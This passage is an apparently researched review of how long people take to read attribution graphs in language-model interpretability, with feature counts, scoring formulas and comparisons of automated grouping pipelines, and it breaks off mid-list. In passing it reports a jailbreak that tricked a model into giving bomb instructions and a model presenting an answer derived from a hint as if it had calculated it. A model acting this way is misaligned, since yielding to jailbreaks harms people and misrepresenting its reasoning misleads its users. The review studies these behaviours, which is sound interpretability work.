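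Ameen Patel, Max Zhang and Nathan Hu wrote in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* that fully annotating a graph "can take one to two researcher-hours".

Apart from Birardi's several days on the Dallas graph, the only estimate in days comes from Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, in the 2025 Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*. He described a short follow-up to one of the team's case studies, in which colleagues looked again at a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its safety training) and found some new details. He thought the experiment and its diagram had taken them "a couple of days", but warned that he had not worked on it himself.

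| Estimate | Work it refers to | Who stated it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few hours" | Understanding the circuit for a prompt of tens of words | Anthropic, March 2025 | Presumably its own team's work |
| About 2 hours | Analysing one prompt, for an experienced person | Birardi, 2025; Birardi and Paulo, 2026 | A Neuronpedia video |
| 1 to 2 researcher-hours | Fully annotating one graph | Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026 | They cite Anthropic's case-study paper |
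| Several days | A newcomer's annotation of the Dallas graph | Birardi, 2025 | His own work |
| "A couple of days" | A follow-up study with a diagram | Ameisen, 2025 | Second-hand, about colleagues |

### Where the figures come from

Birardi and Paulo cite "Lindsey et al., 2025b" for their figure of two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu give the same citation for their figure of one to two hours, but it refers to a different publication in each bibliography. Jack Lindsey was the first author of at least three publications on circuit tracing in 2025, and each team lettered them in its own order.

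Birardi and Paulo use "2025b" to cite *Attribution graphs for dummies*, a Neuronpedia video in which Lindsey and Ameisen appear with Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. Patel, Zhang and Hu use it to cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper with Anthropic's case studies. Both teams also cite a survey of circuit research that Lin announced in August 2025 as the joint work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode. His announcement linked to a YouTube tutorial, quite possibly *Attribution graphs for dummies*.

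The figure in Birardi's 2025 write-up very probably comes from the video too, though he mentions only a Neuronpedia podcast on YouTube. He doesn't say which panellist gave the estimate or what it was based on. He puts the words in quotation marks, but they include a tilde, so he must have shortened the spoken remark.

The source of the other range is harder to locate. Patel, Zhang and Hu cite the whole case-study paper, a very long web page, without pointing to a passage, so readers can't tell from the citation what "fully" covers or how many graphs the range summarises.

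All three estimates in hours come from a small group of people. Anthropic's announcement and the case-study paper came from the same team, and two of that team's lead authors sat on the video panel. Birardi and Paulo also thank Ameisen for feedback on their first experiments. If McGrath or Nanda gave the two-hour figure, it would be an opinion from outside Anthropic. Otherwise "a few hours", "two hours" and "one to two hours" are all one team's estimates of its own speed, and their agreement adds little evidence. Birardi's figure of several days is separate evidence, but it describes a beginner's speed.

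None of the statements, as quoted, includes a number of graphs, a rule for when timing starts and stops, or any indication of how much people differ. They look like recollections. They still have some value, because people who have read many graphs are unlikely to be wrong about whether one takes ten minutes, an afternoon or a week. But a recollection of "about two hours" is too coarse to show whether a new tool has cut the time by a third.

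The estimates also fall from a few hours in early 2025 to one or two in 2026. Researchers may have become faster as the tools improved. The later estimates may equally refer to a narrower task, or "a few" may have meant two.

Everyone who quotes these figures has some reason to want them high. Anthropic was describing a limitation it hoped to overcome, and both 2026 papers introduced automated methods, which look more useful if manual analysis is slow. There is no sign that anyone inflated a number, and one or two hours is a modest claim. But nobody has yet published an estimate made specifically to find out how long the work takes.

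### What the hours include

The three wordings describe different endpoints. Anthropic's few hours are for *understanding* a circuit, which suggests that the work continues until the researcher has an explanation. Birardi's two hours are for *analysing* a prompt, which could end in an explanation or in the conclusion that the graph is unreadable. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives one to two hours for *annotating* a graph, which it defines as grouping the nodes into supernodes, and a person can do that without knowing what the model is doing.

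Annotation in this sense excludes intervention experiments. It is unclear from the wording whether the other two figures include them. Labeling is hard to separate from testing in practice, because researchers rely on interventions when a label is doubtful. Ameisen told Latent Space about a feature the team had labeled "say habit", whose text examples were clear because the next word after the active token was always "habit". For more confusing features, the team gained confidence in the label by removing the feature from the model and checking whether the output changed as the label implied. An estimate that excludes interventions therefore omits some of the work that makes labels trustworthy.

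Generating the graph adds almost no time. Ameisen said that once the infrastructure exists, getting from a prompt to "what happened" takes minutes. He most likely meant only the computation, since a literal reading would contradict his company's estimate of a few hours, and elsewhere in the interview he named labeling and grouping as the most manual parts of the process. He thought neither would be too hard for Claude.

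Birardi and Paulo report that their automated pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU to generate, measure and group one graph. This is machine time, during which a person can do something else, so it can't meaningfully be subtracted from two hours of human time.

Researchers choose a prompt before they open a graph, so per-graph time estimates probably leave out the time spent choosing it. For some of the case studies, the choice came from long familiarity with the model. Ameisen described using Claude every day and noticing things that seemed odd, such as its mistakes in arithmetic or its slightly different personality in French and English. It isn't possible to say how many of those hours belong to a particular graph.

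The two-hour figure is explicitly for someone with experience, and Birardi's several days give some idea of how long the work takes without it. He printed out the features' activations and annotated them by hand, and he stopped when he had an idea for a better method rather than when he had finished a diagram. "Several days" is also calendar time. Three eight-hour days would be 24 hours, twelve times the expert figure, while an hour on each of three evenings would be only three hours. The gap between a beginner and an expert could therefore be very large or quite small.

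None of the hour estimates can include a share of the much larger investment in training the transcoder and building the tools. Ameisen told Latent Space, half in jest, that the company had spent millions and put tens of people on the research that found planning in the model.

Publishing a result takes further work. The researchers sketched the illustrated diagrams in Anthropic's two papers on a whiteboard, then drew each one separately in code. Data visualisation specialists built tools for this, but whoever ran an experiment usually had to produce its diagram too. Ameisen recalled spending "a good amount of time aligning arrows". He said outside researchers don't need drawings of this quality, because anyone can use the plainer interactive interface.

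The jailbreak follow-up gives a rough idea of how these extras add up for an expert team with all its tools in place. Ameisen said that a couple of people had posted it. If two people worked on it full-time for two eight-hour days, the total would be 32 researcher-hours, or sixteen times the two hours for reading one graph. If only one of them worked on it, the total would be 16. Both estimates assume eight-hour days and rely on a second-hand memory, but reading a graph still seems to be a small part of the work behind even a minor publication.

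### The case studies behind the estimates

Anthropic's sense of its own speed comes largely from the work that Lindsey and colleagues published on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied about ten kinds of behaviour, with short prompts and usually one output token to explain at a time. Besides the Dallas question, their cases included these:

- For simple addition, the model works out the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately and then combines them.
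- Asked for the opposite of a word in several languages, it uses many of the same features whatever the language.
- Given a patient's symptoms and asked what to check next, it represents a likely diagnosis and an alternative, and these lead to its question. When the researchers suppressed the likely diagnosis, it asked about the alternative.
- Asked to compute the cosine of a large number, with a hint that five times the cosine is 4, it works backwards from the hint. It writes 0.8 as if it had done the calculation.
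- Tricked into giving instructions for a bomb, it carries on partly because it first wants to finish a grammatical sentence.

These graphs can't all have taken the same time to read, and a single average of two hours would not show the differences. In the Dallas graph, the reader can guess the intermediate step before looking. The medical prompt presumably takes longer because it has several candidate diagnoses, each with its own features.

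A case study also requires much more than one graph, as the study of rhyming poems best shows. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and, only at the end, choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

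The researchers then had to show that the model was using this plan. They suppressed the planned words and the rhyme features at the line break and inserted other rhymes and words. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model ended the line with "habit". According to Ameisen, when they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", it wrote "crabbit". They also inserted a feature for "green", which they had found by analysing a separate poem, and the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". To check that the location mattered, they repeated the intervention at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break.

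The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, so they studied more poems than the few they show readers. If they read ten graphs at two hours each, the reading alone took 20 hours. Ten is a guess, but any plausible number means the case study took several times as long as one graph. Their wrong initial hypothesis may have added time, or saved some by telling them what to look for.

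In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California and with other places, including some that are not U.S. states, which needed stronger interventions before the answer changed. Each new place also required its own set of features.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect. They say even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Two hours is therefore the time it takes to partially explain one token in a case where the method works.

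### The cost of a successful graph

None of the per-graph estimates mentions the roughly three quarters of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight. Anthropic's estimate is for "the circuits we see", a phrase that best fits successful graphs.

If a share *p* of prompts succeeds, each success comes with an average of 1/*p* − 1 failures. The average cost of a success is then

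*C* = *t*(success) + (1/*p* − 1) × *t*(failure)

where *t*(success) and *t*(failure) are the hours spent on a prompt of each kind. With *p* = 1/4 there are three failures for each success. Suppose that a graph takes two hours. If failures take as long as successes, one success costs 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 hours. If the researcher drops each failure after 30 minutes, it costs 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 hours.

| Assumed hours for a successful graph | Hours per success if failures take as long | Hours per success if each failure ends after 30 minutes |
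|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 |

All the inputs are assumptions. The range of one to three hours covers the published estimates, if "a few" means three. The 30-minute figure is invented for illustration, because none of these estimates covers how quickly an expert can tell that a graph can't be interpreted. Some failures could take longer than successes, because a researcher who sees part of a pattern may keep going.

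The success rate is also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues say that it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying insight". The rate applies to one model, one transcoder, and prompts that the team thought worth trying, so someone who uses the public tools on a small open model might succeed more or less often. If every graph takes two hours, a success would take four hours on average at a rate of one in two, and 20 hours at one in ten.

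Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model annotate graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and pick ten for manual review. They found two of the ten interesting. Nobody manually reviewed the other 990, so the result isn't a success rate for random prompts and can't be compared with Anthropic's success rate of one quarter.

The formula also gives an average over many prompts, and a single search can take much longer. If each prompt independently has a one-in-four chance of success and each graph takes two hours, about 32% of researchers would still be without a success after four prompts, or 8 hours.

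The time per success depends heavily on how quickly people give up on bad graphs. Failures take 6 hours in the 8-hour case and 1.5 hours in the 3.5-hour case. A tool that only helped researchers spot bad graphs early could therefore save more than half the time per success. An estimate of the time to annotate one graph would not reflect this saving.

### From one graph to many

Two hours is manageable for a single prompt but becomes a problem when a study needs many graphs. Birardi and Paulo tested their method on the capitals of all 50 U.S. states but had a human-annotated graph only for Dallas. At two hours each, annotating the other 49 would take 98 hours. The real total would probably be lower because the prompts differ only in the city. In his 2025 write-up, Birardi found that about 64% of features carried over between prompts with the same structure, so a person could reuse many labels.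 The 1,000 Wikipedia graphs have much less in common, and at one to two hours each they would take 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-hours.

An attribution graph normally explains one output token, and Ameisen told Latent Space that a model may write 6,000 tokens while reasoning about a question. At two hours a graph, reading a graph for every token would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. He called this infeasible and suggested, as one alternative, analysing a whole series of output tokens together and comparing it with another series.

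## Counts of what a person has to read

The hour estimates come from people's recollections, while software can count the features in a graph exactly. A count is only indirect evidence of effort, because a reader may need ten seconds for one feature and ten minutes for another. But it gives a rough idea of how much of a graph a person could have read in an hour or two.

### How large the graphs are

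Before pruning, the size of a graph depends mainly on how many features are active on each token, and a feature that is active on two tokens counts as two nodes. With the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an average of 88 features were active per token in their 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A prompt of 12 tokens would start with roughly 1,000 active features in the small model and 2,800 in Haiku. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but this often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

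The researcher controls how much of the graph remains by setting a threshold. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps just enough of the highest-ranking ones to reach the chosen share of the total influence, such as 0.8. The published counts for Gemma-2-2B come from several thresholds and two kinds of transcoder, one cross-layer and one with a separate set of features for each layer.

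| Prompts | Transcoder | Threshold | Features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual prompts | Cross-layer, 2.5 million features | 0.8, with a cap of 5,000 | 600 to 5,000 | Birardi and Paulo |
| The same kind of prompt, batch experiments | Cross-layer, 2.5 million features | 0.8, then a second cut at 0.95 | 200 to 700 | Birardi and Paulo |
| Dallas | Cross-layer, 2.5 million features | Second cut, presumably also at 0.95 | 1,182 | Birardi and Paulo |
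| 15 varied prompts | Single-layer (Gemma Scope) | 0.7 | About 585 | *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* |
| Questions about capitals | Single-layer (Gemma Scope) | 0.4 | 40 to 80 | *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* |
| Dallas | Single-layer (Gemma Scope) | 0.4 | 42 | *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* |

According to the settings that Birardi and Paulo list, the range of 600 to 5,000 is the size of a graph after pruning at 0.8, not its raw size. The top of the range is also their cap, so some graphs would presumably be larger without it.

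The two Dallas counts differ by a factor of 28 on the same prompt, mostly because the transcoders and thresholds were different. Quoting a graph's size without these settings leaves out most of what determined it.

### How much people annotate

People annotate only a small part of a graph. The developers of circuit-tracer released 15 reference graphs with human annotations, and Patel, Zhang and Hu found that these contain an average of 33.7 features in 6.6 groups.

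For the public Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo count 21 features in five supernodes. The link to this graph in Hanna and colleagues' paper lists 22 feature nodes, because one feature is active on two tokens. Three of the 22 belong to no group, leaving 19 in groups. Another graph from Hanna and colleagues, for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, has 29 feature nodes in four groups, and 13 of those nodes are in one group for Spanish and other non-English text.

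The 21 features the Dallas annotator picked and the total of 1,182 probably come from different graphs, so they don't reliably show that the annotator picked less than 2% of the features. All 21 have index numbers below 16,000, while a layer of the 2.5-million-feature transcoder has nearly 100,000 features. The annotator was therefore almost certainly looking at a graph from a smaller transcoder, although the paper names the larger one.

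### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of the model's computation a set of features covers. To calculate them, the software ignores the signs of the edges and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Each edge then gives the share of a node's input that comes from one source. For indirect influence, the software multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. If *A* is the matrix of shares, the total influence is

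*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three steps, and so on.

The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight in the average. The replacement score follows the influence from the output all the way back to the prompt:

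replacement = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

where *T* is the influence of the prompt's tokens on the output and *E* is the influence of the error nodes. When a researcher prunes a node or leaves it out of an annotation, its contribution counts as an error.

Suppose the output depends on a feature, which depends on an earlier feature, which depends on a token. At each of these three steps, 20% of the input comes from errors. Completeness is then 0.8. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because only that share of the influence traces back to the prompt instead of ending at an error. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives partial credit, while replacement rewards complete explanations.

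Birardi and Paulo report that the human annotation of the Dallas graph has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The annotated features account for most of the input to the nodes the annotator chose, but only 30% of the influence on the answer passes entirely through them from the prompt. An automated grouping of 458 features scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on the same prompt, so reading more of the graph would probably have raised the human annotation's scores.

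An annotation can't score higher than the graph it comes from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 and 0.61 at the default pruning, while a graph of the same prompt built with single-layer transcoders scores 0.78 and 0.37. If the Dallas annotator also used single-layer transcoders, a replacement score of 0.30 may be close to the maximum.

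An annotator can do a good job and still get a low score. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their own simplified diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but boring features, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a math problem.

### Minutes per feature

One to two hours for 33.7 features comes to about 1.8 to 3.6 minutes per feature, which includes reading the examples, choosing a label and finding a group. At that rate, the Dallas graph with 42 features would take 1.25 to 2.5 hours, a graph with 585 features would take 17 to 35 hours, and the Dallas graph with 1,182 features would take roughly 35 to 70 hours.

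This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an estimate of hours that Patel, Zhang and Hu attribute to Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with counts from annotated graphs of a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

The calculation also assumes that people read only the features they keep. If an annotator opens 100 features to keep 33.7, the rate is 0.6 to 1.2 minutes per feature, and reading all 1,182 would take 12 to 24 hours. The rate would also vary within a graph, since a reader would probably read near-duplicates quickly and the abstract features of the middle layers more slowly.

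### What increases the load

Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so a prompt ten times as long has ten times the features and up to a hundred times the edges. The software can limit the computation by exploring the most influential nodes first and stopping at a set number, but a person may still need to read more of them to understand the answer.

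It is an open question how much more a person has to read when the prompt is longer. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ask whether a few positions would dominate the graph of a text with thousands of tokens, or whether the computation would spread across many. If a few dominate, a long prompt might need little more reading than a short one.

**General claims.** The survey by Lindsey and colleagues compares attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general. To learn that, a researcher has to study many related prompts and work out what they have in common. The features may differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them.

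The same team's study of two-digit addition found 2,931 features that are prominent on these problems in the team's 18-layer model. At 1.8 to 3.6 minutes each, labeling them all would take 87 to 174 hours. The researchers could work faster by plotting a feature's activity over all 10,000 possible problems, which let them see the pattern at a glance. This method doesn't work for ordinary prose. When they labeled the addition features from text examples alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as concluding that a feature represents any sum ending in 5 when it represents a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

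A standard attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it sometimes leaves out the part that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it also came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in the question without showing how the model identified B as correct.

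To explain where a head attends, a researcher has to look at pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved. In simplified form,

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activities of features at the two positions and *w*ᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. With 100 active features at each position, this gives 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of positions. Software could rank the pairs and discard most of them, but the reader would have to understand two features for every pair that remained. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that several heads may share one behaviour, in which case studying them one at a time could be misleading.

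### What reduces the load

The simplest way to reduce the reading is to prune more. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of a graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The hours in the table assume that every node takes 1.8 to 3.6 minutes.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Illustrative hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 7 to 14 |
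| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 4 to 8 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of nodes falls by almost 90% and completeness by a third. Pruning can remove something essential to the explanation. Patel, Zhang and Hu pruned graphs for 100 questions about capitals at the strict threshold of 0.4, and one graph had no feature left for the intermediate state or country. A reader who saw only that graph might have concluded that the model doesn't use an intermediate step.

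The amount a person has to read also depends on the type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contains a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer, so the reader doesn't have to label the same thing seven times. But the single-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

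Some researchers build circuits from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* cites a 2026 paper by Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann titled *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*. Using neurons avoids the need to train a transcoder and the reconstruction errors it introduces. But neurons are harder to label than features. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder gave more interpretable units than neurons did. A neuron circuit with fewer nodes could therefore take as long to read as a larger feature circuit.

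A more radical option is to train models that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

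One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The node count isn't comparable with an attribution graph's, because a single neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another counts as three nodes.

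The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, unlike in ordinary models.

Making models sparse reduces their capability. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain an existing model, they tried training a sparse one alongside it and translating between the two, but the results are preliminary.

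Gao and colleagues chose three of these tiny circuits because they looked simple, and spent "roughly a researcher-day" interpreting each by hand. For the 12-node circuit, an eight-hour day comes to 40 minutes per node, more than ten times the time per node calculated above for attribution graphs. In that day, the researchers also removed superfluous nodes that the software had left in and checked their descriptions of the nodes with activation patching. Much of this work doesn't shrink in proportion to the circuit, so a circuit with a sixteenth of the nodes could take far more than a sixteenth of the time.

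## Human and automated grouping and labeling compared

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, three teams published pipelines that automatically group and label the parts of an attribution graph, and each team compared some of its results with human work. The pipelines group features using different evidence: how the features respond to extra prompts, which words they depend on and which outputs they promote, or what a language model writes about them.

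### Grouping by response to extra prompts

A feature's activity on a single prompt is often ambiguous. For example, a feature that fires on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt might be responding to that word or helping to produce the next one. Birardi and Paulo settle such cases by running the features on extra sentences, which they call probe prompts.

A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them in similar wording. The probes for Dallas include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The software measures each influential feature on every probe and condenses the results into seven numbers, the feature's activation signature. One of them shows how concentrated the feature's activity is:

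concentration = (peak − mean) / peak

The peak is the feature's highest activity on a probe, and the mean is its average over the probe's tokens. A feature that reaches 10 on one of ten tokens and 0 on the rest scores 0.9. If it stays at 6 on the other nine, it scores 0.36. The signature uses the median score over the probes.

Fixed thresholds turn the signature into one of four roles. The software tries the rules in this order and stops at the first one that fits:

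1. A *dictionary* feature is most active on one particular token in at least 80% of the probes, and never on a different one.
2. A *say-X* feature sits in layer 7 or later and almost always peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", with at most half as much activity on content words.
3. A *relationship* feature has a concentration below 0.45, which means that it is active across much of the sentence.
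4. A *concept* feature is almost anything that remains, typically a feature that responds to several related content words.

The software names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active. For a say-X feature, it looks for a content word up to seven tokens away, forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on "is". On the probes it fired on several function words, most strongly on the "the" just before "capital", so the software named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The Dallas graph has eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)".

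Anyone who disagrees with an assignment can look up which threshold caused it. The exact thresholds seem to matter little. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main ones by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed role. The number of roles is more arbitrary, since three statistical methods for finding natural clusters in the signatures put the best number of clusters between 8 and 13.

To compare these supernodes with human ones, Birardi and Paulo tested whether the features in them could change the model's answer. Their only human annotation was the public Dallas graph, so the target answer in every test was "Austin". For each of the other 49 states, the program ran a prompt about a city in that state, suppressed features from that state's graph and amplified features from the Dallas graph. A state counted as a success if "Austin" appeared in the model's continuation.

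| Dallas features amplified | Successes out of 49 | Average number of features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automated supernodes | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human supernodes | 38 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 | 100 |
| The 21 most influential features, ungrouped | 3 | 21 |
| Human supernodes with their names shuffled | 0 | 3.4 |

The main text attributes the Dallas supernodes to the human annotation, but the appendix shows that they came from it only when the researchers tested the human supernodes. Otherwise, the automated pipeline supplied its own. The pipeline always supplied the features to suppress, about 1,250 per state, so even the test of the human supernodes took only one of its two inputs from the human annotation.

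A difference of two states is too small to show that either set of supernodes is better. The human-made ones succeeded with an average of 4 features, compared with 97 for the automated ones, and usually needed less amplification. They also worked for Missouri and North Dakota, where the automated ones failed. The program uses the names to choose which features to amplify, so the complete failure with shuffled names shows that it matters which features have which name.

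Two details complicate the comparison. For both sets of supernodes, the program tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features at various strengths and counted a state as a success if any of them worked. It tried only one combination for the ungrouped features. In an earlier version of the test, the ungrouped features were given the automated labels and tested with all seven combinations, and the 200 most influential features then succeeded for 82% of states, the same share as the automated supernodes. Birardi and Paulo credit the labels for this, but some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The human annotation also probably comes from a different transcoder, judging by its feature numbers, so the test may compare two sets of features as well as two ways of grouping them.

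Birardi and Paulo also swapped every state with every other, for a total of 2,450 pairs. The automated supernodes succeeded for 72.8% of pairs when the program could pick the best combination for each pair, and for 43.6% with the best fixed combination. Random features succeeded for less than 5%, but they still removed the original answer in 83% of swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled ones. So if the answer disappears when a supernode is suppressed, that is weak evidence that the supernode's label is right.

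The success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo had no human annotations for these topics, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better on the painters or whether the graphs were poor.

### Grouping by inputs and effects

A human reader usually judges a feature by the texts on which it fires and the tokens it promotes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, argue that this evidence is too local, because a feature can depend on words much earlier in the text and affect outputs much later. They measured the dependence on earlier words in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that the eight preceding tokens explained most of what made a neuron fire only in the first three layers.

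ADAG (short for Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs) works on a set of related prompts instead of a single one, and in these experiments its units were neurons. For each neuron that contributes enough to the output, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

input*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ*

output*ⱼ* = *m* · ∂*yⱼ*/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activity, *xᵢ* is the vector for input token *i*, and *yⱼ* is the logit of candidate output *j*. The derivatives measure sensitivity to small changes, as in edge attribution patching. The input list therefore estimates how much of the neuron's activity comes from each input token, and the output list estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of each candidate output.

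The software then compares the profiles of every pair of neurons. Let *a* be the cosine similarity of their input lists and *b* that of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The software sets negative values to zero and combines the two by their harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

It averages the result over all prompts on which both neurons appear. The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that depend on the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group.

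Spectral clustering turns these similarities into supernodes. It treats them as links of different strengths in a network and divides the network into *k* groups, keeping strong links inside the groups where it can. A person sets *k*, and Arora and colleagues chose 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. Within the resulting groups, practically no pairs of neurons had opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs when they used k-means, a standard method. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that members are much closer to their own group than to the next one. Arora and colleagues compared their groups with those from other algorithms, but not with groups that a person had formed.

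They did compare descriptions. ADAG uses two language models, an explainer and a simulator, to write and score them. For the input side, the explainer reads prompts with the words that activate the supernode highlighted, and writes a description. The simulator reads only the description and the plain prompts, and predicts how strongly each word activates the supernode. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, so 1 is a perfect prediction. The output side works the same way, with possible answers in place of the words of the prompt.

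For the comparison, Arora and colleagues used eight supernodes they had made by hand in an earlier study of the Dallas question. An expert described each supernode from the same information the explainer received, and the simulator scored both descriptions.

| Supernode (scores rounded) | Inputs, expert | Inputs, LLM | Outputs, expert | Outputs, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
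| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

On inputs, the expert and the language model had almost equal mean scores, 0.779 and 0.774. The expert scored higher on "Texas" and all three "say" groups, and the language model scored higher on the other four. On outputs, the expert's mean was 0.648 and the language model's was 0.812. The language model scored higher on seven groups and tied with the expert on the eighth.

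The language model had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and only the one with the highest simulator score counted. Arora and colleagues mention no such selection for the expert, and they found that going from 5 candidates to 20 raised the scores substantially. If each had made only one attempt, the expert might well have scored higher on inputs, and the gap on outputs would probably have been smaller.

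The scores also apply to descriptions that a reader of the graph may never see. These can run to several sentences, and another language model condenses them into a label of a few words, which is not scored. Some of the descriptions are plainly confused. The one for a group about Iowa, for example, connects "Rapids" with New York City, although Cedar Rapids is in Iowa.

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on the state capitals to test whether it reproduced their manual analysis. When they switched off the group "capital city first token", the most likely answer to the Dallas question changed from "Austin" to "Texas". When they switched off "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. They consider these results, which the pipeline produced without human involvement, a match with the manual ones.

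The automated graph is less clear than the manual one in two respects. First, it puts the city and the state into one group, and none of the 25 groups active on this prompt has a label for Texas alone. The manual graph separates them, which a reader needs in order to tell whether the model goes from Dallas to Texas before it reaches Austin. Second, 22 of the 25 groups changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points when switched off. Several have labels such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", which a reader has to recognise as irrelevant.

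### Grouping by description

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* takes a more direct approach and has a language model read and sort the features much as a person would. The model is GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI. It first describes each feature in the pruned graph, using five texts on which the feature fires and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

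1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them. It can leave features out.
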